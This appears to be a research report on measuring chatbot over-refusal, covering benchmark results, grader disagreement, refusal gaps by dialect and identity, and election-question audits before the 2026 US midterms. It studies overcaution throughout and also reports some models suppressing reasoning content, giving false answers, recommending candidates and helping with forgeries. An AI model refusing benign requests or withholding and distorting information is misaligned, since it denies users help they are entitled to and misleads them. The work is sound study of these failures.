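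*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers left out material from its reasoning, particularly when prompts mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilization. This is stronger evidence of suppression than a short answer, because the model had already produced the missing content. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) checked Chinese models against facts drawn from 20 answers by an uncensored model. One of them, Qwen3, usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave a true one, so repeated trials can show that a model has information it normally withholds.

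*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the form of noncompliance varied between languages. If testers count only refusals, a model that refuses openly in one language and evades in another will look more permissive in the second.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines 6,720 replies from eight models, which answered 28 debate topics five times under each of six length conditions. The study measured which arguments each reply included, put first and developed at length. By comparing answers of similar length, a tester can distinguish a model that avoids an argument from one that is merely brief.

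## Test sets of harmless prompts, and who is refused more often

AI developers usually measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound like dangerous ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern, has 250 safe questions in English, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing a few words in the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, became one about killing a person. Because the test includes both kinds, a model can't score well by answering everything or by refusing everything.

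Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part when it ran with Meta's standing instructions. Without them, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Meta dropped the instructions after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized the refusals. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to words such as "killing" regardless of the rest of the question. Early web filters had reacted in the same way to the "Dick" in Dick Armey's name.

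Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated it in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a cautious model might still reject, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). The trade-off Judge Becker described for web filters evidently applied to chatbots as well.

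The hard subset may contain many mislabeled prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that could be 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting the prompts that models refused also selects for labeling mistakes, unless somebody removes them afterwards. Some refusals on the hard subset are therefore probably correct.

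### Current models on the public sets

In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, once each (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Two other models judged every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only when both classified it as one. These are the refusal rates of four of the models on five sets of harmless prompts.

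| Test set | Prompts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSTest** | 250 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **PHTest** | 2,027 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| **EVOREFUSE** | 582 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| **OR-Bench, hard subset** | 1,319 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| **FalseReject** | 1,187 | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |

XSTest can no longer distinguish between good models, because a difference of 0.4 percentage points is a single question. EVOREFUSE and FalseReject, both from 2025, can still distinguish between them. But the same model's false-positive rate can be below 1% on one test set and above 15% on another.

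The table covers only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic also runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or while Opus 5 answers it. On the hard OR-Bench subset, the classifier blocked another 17.4% of prompts, so 23.6% would have gone unanswered in total. Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the four models on this subset, but it was more restrictive than Gemini 3.1 Pro once classifier blocks were included. Across all 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, classifiers blocked 794 for Opus 5, 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

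The measured refusal rate also depends on how prompts are labeled. PHTest labels another 1,149 prompts controversial rather than harmless, and Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of them. Counting these prompts as acceptable would raise its refusal rate on PHTest from 5.7% to 10.9%.

### Three graders, three rates

Röttger and colleagues read every reply, then tested two automated methods on the same replies: searching for opening phrases such as "I cannot", and asking GPT-4 to classify each reply. For Llama 2 with its original instructions, human readers found full or partial refusals to 59.6% of the safe questions, compared with 48.4% for the phrase search and 36% for GPT-4. All three methods ranked the models in roughly the same order, so the automated ones may be good enough for choosing between products, but not for estimating how often a product refuses.

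Phrase searches have since become less reliable, as the AI Watchman team found when GPT-5 worded its refusals in new ways. They also miscount some replies that start with sympathy as refusals, as when GPT-4 said it was sorry to hear about a user's dead hamster and then explained how to dispose of it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. In Jordan's test, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search found a rate of 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

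Graders also disagree about whether redirecting the user counts as refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told human graders to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but holds back the core of what the user asked for. On a set of harmful prompts, however, the automatic classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) counted replies as engagement if they sent the user to support services. A reply that only linked to a state election site would be a refusal under the first rule but engagement under the second.

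### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports how often the company's models refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's own set of test prompts covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company ran the prompts through the API twice, once without instructions and once with the standing instructions of its consumer app, claude.ai.

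| Model | API, no instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1** | 0% | 0.34% |
| **Opus 5** | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| **Fable 5** | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions made Fable 5.1 slightly more restrictive and considerably safer, raising the share of harmful requests it handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%. The value of this change depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 100 were harmful, the instructions would prevent about five harmful replies and cause about 34 wrongful refusals in 10,000 requests. The five harmful replies may still be worse than the refusals, depending on the subject.

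Opus 5 refused 0.09% of Anthropic's benign prompts and 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench subset, or 23.6% of that subset when classifier blocks are counted. The rates differ mainly because of the choice of prompts, but also because Anthropic ran its test without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the same document that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless requests.

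The figures also don't show the trend reliably. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, gives refusal rates of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were concentrated in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic revises its prompts between releases, so the fall from 0.23% to zero may partly reflect a different test.

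OpenAI built the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around real conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." For over-refusal, it plots the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones instead of stating a rate. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both and was less likely to add judgmental caveats. These results support a claim of progress, but users cannot learn from them how often to expect a refusal.

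### From a hard test to ordinary use

Difficult prompts are useful for finding faults because ordinary ones produce too few refusals to study. Cui and colleagues give this as their reason for not sampling natural prompts. The rate that users meet is an average over everything they ask,

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *w* is the share of real, acceptable requests that are of a certain type and each *r* is the refusal rate for that type. A test on hard prompts measures one *r* and leaves its *w* unknown. Suppose that one acceptable request in 1,000 is like those in the hard OR-Bench subset, that a chatbot blocks 23.6% of these, and that it blocks 0.01% of the rest. Users would then meet a refusal on 0.034% of their acceptable requests, about one in 3,000.

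Only the companies can measure this directly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data from real use of Fable 5, in which more than 95% of sessions involved no "fallback", meaning that no safeguard limited the model. The remaining share, up to 5% of sessions, is up to 500 times the 0.01% of benign prompts that Fable 5 refused in Anthropic's test, which had such safeguards switched off. That share is not a false-positive rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the interventions were correct.

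Neither of the two original test sets is much use for measuring refusals of civic queries. None of XSTest's ten types of prompt concerns voting or how government works. The closest are historical events and the details of public figures and institutions, such as the address of the White House, with 25 questions each. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused two of the questions about public figures and institutions and partly refused one more. The details it withheld included an email address for Britain's National Health Service. Even if a model now answered all 25, its true refusal rate on such questions could be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OR-Bench sorts its prompts by kind of harm, such as violence, privacy and hate. A search of its 80,000 prompts for "vote" or "ballot" might find some matches, but they would be softened versions of harmful requests, such as ones about election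 fraud, and few voters ask questions like these.

The gap matters because blocking a whole subject, as Gemini did with elections in 2024, would hardly change a model's score on XSTest or OR-Bench.

### Refusals on politics

OpenAI has a separate test for political questions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political standpoints. Some prompts were neutral and others deliberately provocative. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the graders looked for five faults:

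- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side better than the other
- avoiding a political question without good reason

GPT-5 Thinking rated each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3.

The 30% drop in the overall score does not show that GPT-5 refused fewer political questions. If that score is an average of five equal parts, unnecessary refusals could have stayed the same while the other four faults fell by 37.5%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and one of the models under test, so any fault it fails to detect would be missed in its own answers. Researchers called for an independent replication, which would need to report the refusal score separately to show whether unnecessary refusals fell.

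Anthropic also tests political even-handedness and election integrity separately from its general over-refusal rate. In July 2026, it introduced an election test that runs over several turns of conversation, and reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. That result doesn't measure how many legitimate questions about elections the model refused. A refusal rate for ordinary election questions would directly test whether Anthropic meets its own published standard.

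Unlike an outsider, a developer testing its own model can run the exact product that customers use, see which layer produced each refusal and draw questions from real conversations. Both companies made limited use of these advantages in their published rates, since they ran these safety tests without their production safeguards. But a developer cannot establish alone that its idea of a benign request is right. A company that considers election questions too risky to answer will not put them among its benign prompts. Outsiders also can't check whether a company trained its model on prompts like those in a private test.

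### The same question from different people

An average can also hide a disparate impact. To look for one, a researcher sends the same question twice and changes only a detail about the user, such as a stated race, a dialect or a level of education. The questions that get the same result both times cancel out. If the model refuses *x* questions only for the first user and *y* only for the second, out of *n*, the difference in refusal rates is (*x* − *y*)/*n*, with a standard error of

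√(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If 90 of 2,000 questions are refused only for the first user and 50 only for the second, the refusal rates differ by 2 percentage points, give or take 1.2. Some of those 140 differences will be due to chance. Jordan resent harmless prompts to six models that had refused them, and between 2% and 15% of the prompts got both answers and refusals over four more attempts. Sending an identical prompt twice shows how often the outcome changes when the user details stay the same.

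Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that all three models were less accurate for users who had less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users and talked down to them more often.

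Haq and Saldías tested whether models react to a stated identity or to the way people write. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics and asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, for a one-sentence response to each. They wrote each request in six versions. In three, the user began by saying he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive who needed help. In the other three, the user gave no identity and made the request in standard English, African American English or Singapore English.

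Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the user who said he was Black than the one who said he was White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean. Haq and Saldías attribute this to aggressive safety filters that respond to stated identities, and describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around them.

Their counts suggest that most of the failures happened because the prompts were incomplete. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, which is a natural response to a fragment like "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Only 38 were open refusals, and the user who said he was White received the most of them, 15.

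| Version of the request | Evasive replies | Share of 2,219 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Says he is Black** | 630 | 28% |
| **Says he is White or Singaporean (average of the two)** | 424 | 19% |
| **African American English, no stated identity** | 116 | 5% |
| **Standard English, no stated identity** | 95 | 4% |
| **Singapore English, no stated identity** | 16 | 1% |

Adding any introduction raised the evasion rate from 4% to about 19%, even when the user was White or Singaporean. The extra words about being a sales executive and needing help may have made it less clear what the model was supposed to complete. African American English produced slightly more evasions than standard English. Singapore English produced fewer, but that version's instruction was "You write one short sentence answer", which may have been clearer.

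The gap between the Black and White users is harder to dismiss, because those two prompts differed by one word. But it comes from a single template and one fairly small model. Testing several differently worded introductions would show whether the gap persists, and testing an irrelevant one, such as "I'm a tall man", would show how much any added sentence affects refusals. Whatever the cause, a user who has to repeat his request because he mentioned his race is worse off, though less so than a user who gets no answer.

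Other tests of dialect and identity have found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused to rate the traits of people who wrote tweets in either standard or African American English. A small Llama model refused 11% of the time for both dialects when it saw the two versions together. Training meant to make it fairer lowered the rates unequally, to 5.46% for African American English and 2.85% for standard English. Declining to judge strangers by their tweets is arguably the right response, though. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models. It lists the language of the prompt and the sampling settings among the possible causes of refusal it did not test.

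### Classifiers and dialect

Haq and Saldías ran both models on their own machines, so the test did not include the separate classifiers that companies put around their products. Dialect may matter most in those classifiers. Earlier research they review found that detectors of harmful content disproportionately flag African American English, even when the text never mentions race, because its grammar and word choice can affect the score. Such a classifier could in principle flag a question about polling hours because of how the voter writes.

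The same bias can get into models during training. Deas and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove African American English from training data more often than other text. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which score possible answers while a chatbot is in training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often preferred standard English. These results give a reason to expect prompts in African American English to fare worse, though none of them measures how often a current chatbot refuses such prompts.

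Refusals can also depend on which people a request is about, regardless of who sends it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Llama model. All three refused most often when a request concerned Jews or Muslims, and rarely when it concerned Christians or atheists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, and Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Low refusal rates for abusive requests leave some groups with less protection, while high rates are a problem when the request is an ordinary question about a group's history or rights.

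Image models can show similar gaps. In *VISTA* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests to describe Asian people in pictures and 35.4% of requests to describe Black people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Four other models refused at most 2.2% for any group, so the gaps are not inherent in the task.

### Language and health questions

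*HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted replies in which a model openly declined a question and gave no useful information. GPT-4o did this 16 times in 3,600 replies, or 0.44%. Fourteen of the 16 were in Swahili and Zulu, although those languages made up only two ninths of the questions. This is unlikely to be chance, but an awkward translation could make a harmless question sound strange. Translating the refused questions back into English and asking them again would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the language. *HealMed* adds that the differences may reflect company policies as well as the models themselves. Newer models had almost no such refusals; GPT-5.4 had two and Gemini 3 Flash had none.

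Anthropic's rates could hide the same pattern, because it publishes one figure for seven languages combined. If Fable 5.1's 0.34% on claude.ai came entirely from one language, the rate for that language would be about 2.4%. The seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. They do not include Spanish, the most common language after English among American voters.

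*HealMed* covers medicine in general and has no separate rate for sexual and reproductive health. GPT-5.4's refusal rate for contraception or abortion could be much higher than its overall 0.06%, just as web filters blocked pages about condoms and safe sex much more often than average. The closest to a direct measurement is AI Watchman's copying test, in which GPT-4.1 repeatedly refused pages about abortion. A better test would ask about contraception, abortion and sexually transmitted infections in both clinical terms and everyday slang. A model that answers only the clinical version is reacting to vocabulary, and the people who know the clinical terms probably need the answer least.

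## Voter questions to chatbots before the 2026 US midterms

The public test sets contain few questions that a voter would ask, but four organizations tested chatbots on elections before the US midterms of November 3, 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, gives the most detailed account. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search products and published its main figures in a press release, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice tested whether chatbots would go along with conspiracy theories about elections. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the center's brief, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Forum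 AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the fourth test, which covers all kinds of news, including elections.

| Audit | Systems | Questions | When | Graders and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISD** | Six models, five through APIs and Meta's through its app | 150 voter questions and 50 leading ones about ten states, in English and Spanish | June 2026 | Analysts and an AI model, using answers compiled from official sources |
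| **States United** | ChatGPT and Google AI | Registration, dates, polling places, mail voting, candidates and counting in six states | Fall 2025 and winter 2026 | Accuracy, completeness and mention of the official state site |
| **Brennan Center** | Major chatbots | Election conspiracy theories, with repeated follow-up questions | February to August 2026 | Whether the chatbot disputed the theory, and whether its facts and citations were sound |
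| **Forum AI** | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | 3,136 prompts on news and current affairs | Published in May 2026 | AI judges tuned to match experts on accuracy, neutrality and sources |

### Almost no refusals in the ISD test

None of the headline figures is a refusal rate. In the ISD test, de la Fuente and colleagues had a code for replies that declined to answer, but they published no count for it. They graded 71% of the 900 English replies to ordinary voter questions as accurate and complete, and 29% as incomplete, outdated or wrong, so at most nine can have been refusals, allowing for rounding.

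The leading questions, such as "Can a voting machine flip my vote in Minnesota?", produced another 300 English replies. About 91% refuted the false or misleading claim, and four affirmed it. Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark hedged in 20 more, so at most four replies were refusals.

These low numbers are weak evidence about the Gemini app. The ISD researchers used a consumer app only for Meta, which offered no comparable API, and an API test would have missed Google's 2024 election block.

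Meta's result is therefore the most useful for tracking change. In March 2024, Meta AI responded to all six of Proof News' voting questions with a link to a federal website. In June 2026, it answered nearly all of the 150 English questions, but only 61% of its replies were accurate and complete. Meta AI's main problem seems to have changed from withholding answers to giving inaccurate or incomplete ones, although the two tests used different questions.

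### Missing steps and old rules

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 89% | 82% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 84% | 60% to 64% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 66% | about 56% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 64% | about 50% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 63% | 40% |
| **Muse Spark** | 61% | 38% |
| **All six** | 71% | 55% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude follow from the drops that de la Fuente and colleagues reported. Across all six models, 16% of the English answers were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% wrong. Refusing every question would have prevented the wrong and outdated answers, about 12% of the total, but withheld about six complete answers for each one prevented.

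Incomplete answers account for about 10 points of the 16-point gap between the languages and outdated or wrong answers for the other 6, so refusals can have contributed very little. Copilot showed a different disparity in 2024, when it blocked English questions most often. The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so their omissions were not due to brevity.

The coding rules defined an "incomplete" reply as one with a correct core that could still lead a voter to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or get turned away. The researchers acknowledge that some of these replies omitted only details that were useful but not essential, and they do not say how many. They rechecked 300 replies for consistency but did not report how often the coders agreed. The 16% figure for incomplete replies is therefore less reliable than the 12% figure for outdated and wrong answers, which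 required less interpretation.

Some of the wrong and outdated answers could also do more harm than others. In Arizona, voters had five calendar days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, which made the deadline Sunday, November 8. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, which would have been Tuesday, November 10, and a voter who relied on it could have lost their vote. In Pennsylvania, all six models warned, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ended that rule in 2025. A voter who believed the warning before mailing a ballot would have dated the envelope, but one who had already mailed it without a correct date might have thought it wouldn't be counted.

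Some replies suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, but some states make this a crime in certain circumstances. Muse Spark twice incorrectly gave Election Day as November 4. A refusal with a link to the state's election website would have been better than these answers.

Voters could also miss a rule because they did not know to ask about it. Utah requires four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about the digits, chatbots explained the signature check in 10 of 12 replies. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check.

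The ISD figures probably overstate the national error rate, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies. They also asked each question once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Official sites and candidate lists

States United Democracy Center collected nearly 1,000 responses. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a verifiable factual error. Neither platform made any such errors in the second round. If each platform supplied about 250 responses in that round, a true error rate of about 1% could have produced no errors. Some of Google's summaries were replaced by bare lists of links, which contain no claims about voting. If the group counted these lists as responses, they would have lowered Google's error rate without making its answers more accurate.

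The gap between this 0% and ISD's 12% may come largely from differences in the questions. States United asked about routine matters, while more than half of ISD's voter questions were about a particular state's procedures or recent changes to them.

ChatGPT mentioned the official state election site in 39.4% of responses and Google AI in 55.6%. According to the press release, the platforms directed voters to these sites less than half the time, which is true on average but not for Google AI. A response could answer the question in full and also mention the site, so neither figure is a redirection rate in the sense used here. A low figure can mean that the chatbot answered without giving a link, which leaves voters no easy way to check the answer.

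The clearest omissions were of candidates. ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor. Candidates could still enter several of these races that winter, so an accurate list soon went out of date, but voters had no way to tell that names were missing. An omitted candidate also loses a chance to be considered, as Kelley Ross did when a filter blocked his site. ISD did not ask about candidates, so GPT-5.5's 89% does not cover the subject on which States United found ChatGPT weakest.

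Chatbots may do worse on local races. Finn, Bell and colleagues checked how well generative AI answered questions about the midterms and found that its answers skewed toward national politics and that it sometimes invented answers to questions that needed nuance.

### Correct rebuttals with wrong details

Brennan Center researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. According to Hendrix, every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated questioning. Yet a third of the responses contained a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults. About one response in six must have had both (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2). Norden said that many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. The claims citing those pages may still have been correct.

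These error rates don't apply to questions about how to vote, which the center did not test. It also tested some requests that chatbots ought to refuse. Most chatbots declined to write 100 prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud, but Grok wrote them. One version of ChatGPT refused to forge a document from the Department of Homeland Security and instead offered a labeled parody from a "Department of Hypothetical Security." A faster version then removed the label and restored the department's real name.

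The center repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report that only one of the companies behind the six image generators they tested had made real safety improvements. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own. Underblocking of fake images therefore remained common while chatbots rarely refused voters' questions.

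### What the 90% failure rate counts

Forum AI reported that 90% of chatbot answers to questions about the midterms had a material flaw, meaning that they contained a factual error, leaned clearly toward one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or sources. One of Forum AI's own experts nevertheless used the headline "The tools are wrong 90% of the time" for the Anchor Change newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact-check*.

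The 90% figure is even less suitable as a refusal rate. A bare refusal would pass all three checks because it makes no factual claim, takes no side and cites nothing, so a chatbot that refused every election question could have a failure rate of 0%.

It is also unclear why the combined figure is so high. Across all topics, about 30% of responses had a factual error, nearly a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Together these faults could affect at most about 70% of responses. Either bias or bad sourcing must have been much more common in election answers, or the combined figure must also count sources other than state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg refers more loosely to "source selection", which could include the commercial sources cited in over 45% of all responses.

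Errors by the AI judges could also add to the total. The judges agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. If three independent checks each wrongly failed 14% of sound answers, 36% of faultless answers would fail at least one (1 − 0.86³). The real effect is probably smaller, because some disagreements must have been faults that the judges missed.

Forum AI counted Iran, the economy and AI as voting-relevant topics along with election procedures, so the 36% figure is not an error rate for voting instructions either. Its comparison of the chatbots is more useful. Across all topics, ChatGPT made factual errors in about 9% of responses, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. ISD used different questions and graders but also found the GPT model best and Gemini second, with Claude and Grok well behind.

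### Official data that arrived after the tests

Google and OpenAI announced in September and October that they were adding official voting data, after these audits had collected most or all of their answers. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that their June results may not fully reflect Anthropic's and OpenAI's partnerships with Democracy Works. ISD's API tests would have missed the TurboVote banner in Claude's app whenever they were run. Nobody appears to have repeated the audits on the products people used in the last weeks of the campaign.

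The audits also took place too early to record Google's AI Mode refusing to name the winner of the 2020 election. Three of the four audits did not include Microsoft's Copilot, the other chatbot that broadly blocked election questions in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* provides some evidence that Microsoft no longer blocked every election question. It describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The claims came from a Russia-linked fake video that appeared the day after early voting began there.

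The main loss had probably shifted from refusals to incomplete and wrong answers by 2026. Gemini's app had refused 90% of a set of factual questions about the British election in 2024, and nothing comparable turned up in the United States in 2026. But the audits can't show how large the shift was, because they used different questions, products and definitions of a complete answer. Measuring it would require putting the 2024 questions, with updated dates and names, to the 2026 apps. The shift may also partly reflect what researchers chose to count, since the 2024 audits were designed to measure blocking and the 2026 audits mainly graded answers.

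### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Companies kept the rule that a chatbot should not tell users how to vote, which many people would defend. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had told ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". By that standard, declining to recommend a candidate is the correct response.

In practice, chatbots often named a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reports that chatbots were recommending candidates.

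Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested what such advice would be worth. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash, working through files of 20 people at a time, named a party for each. The researchers then scored the match between voter and party as

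−Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*|,

where *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and *w* is the importance the voter gave the issue. A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement on an important issue lowers the score most.

In just over half of cases, Gemini chose a party that matched the voter better than the one they had supported. It chose the same party in just over a third of cases and a worse match in about 12%. The average gain in match was 7.84, equivalent to the party being about 1.6 points closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

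People also vote on other issues and on candidates' competence, so this does not show that half of German voters chose badly. Any method that matches voters to parties on these three issues would tend to do better on those issues than voters' real choices. In a stricter comparison, Gemini agreed with the formula, which always picks the closest party, for 68% of voters.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 19%. That is a net difference of about 600 people, most of whom the formula had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. The researchers could not identify the cause of these differences.

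It is also unclear whether Gemini received people's votes. The description of the method lists the party each person voted for among the columns in the uploaded files, but elsewhere the study says that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If the votes were included, they may have influenced Gemini's advice. Gemini cannot simply have copied them, because it named a different party for most people.

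University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) similarly found that all of the most popular chatbots tended to favor certain parties when asked for voting advice, and the researchers judged them unsuitable for it. A consistent tilt matters more in a chatbot than in a friend because it affects everyone who asks.

Whether declining is an over-refusal depends on what the user asks. When someone asks whom to vote for without giving any preferences, any name would reflect the model's own leanings, so declining is proper neutrality. But the question is mostly factual when the user states priorities and asks which party comes closest. Germany's federal agency for civic education offers voters the same service through Wahl-O-Mat, a website whose matching method is public. A chatbot that gives no help with that request withholds useful information, which probably hurts people who know little about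 politics the most. Gemini's tilt toward the AfD is a good reason to show each party's position on each issue, with sources, so the voter can check the match. Such a reply would give the voter most of what they need even if it didn't name the closest party.

Taylor's request was harder because the answer depended on a forecast. If Bass was already sure to advance, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. A chatbot could have explained that reasoning and supplied the latest polls without choosing for Taylor. In the end, Bass and Raman both advanced.

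### Hedging and softened party language

A chatbot that never recommends a party can still influence voters through how it describes the parties. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this with party statements from Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch equivalent. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage about a party's position and asked them to state that position briefly. The test covered 15 parties and 485 combinations of party and policy. Three other AI models judged each reply by majority vote, without human checks.

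The researchers then changed the passage. These are the average scores for Germany, and the Dutch scores followed the same order.

| Evidence in the passage | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Clear** | 97% |
| **Missing** | 86% |
| **Vague** | 85% |
| **Contradictory** | 80% |

The study also checked for false uncertainty, or hedging or declining to commit when the evidence is clear. This resembles over-refusal but is milder, since the user gets a reply but not a usable answer. The calibration score combined false uncertainty with other faults, but an overall score of 97% on clear evidence suggests that it was uncommon. The opposite fault, false certainty, was a bigger problem. When the passage was vague, the models disclosed its limits only 61% of the time.

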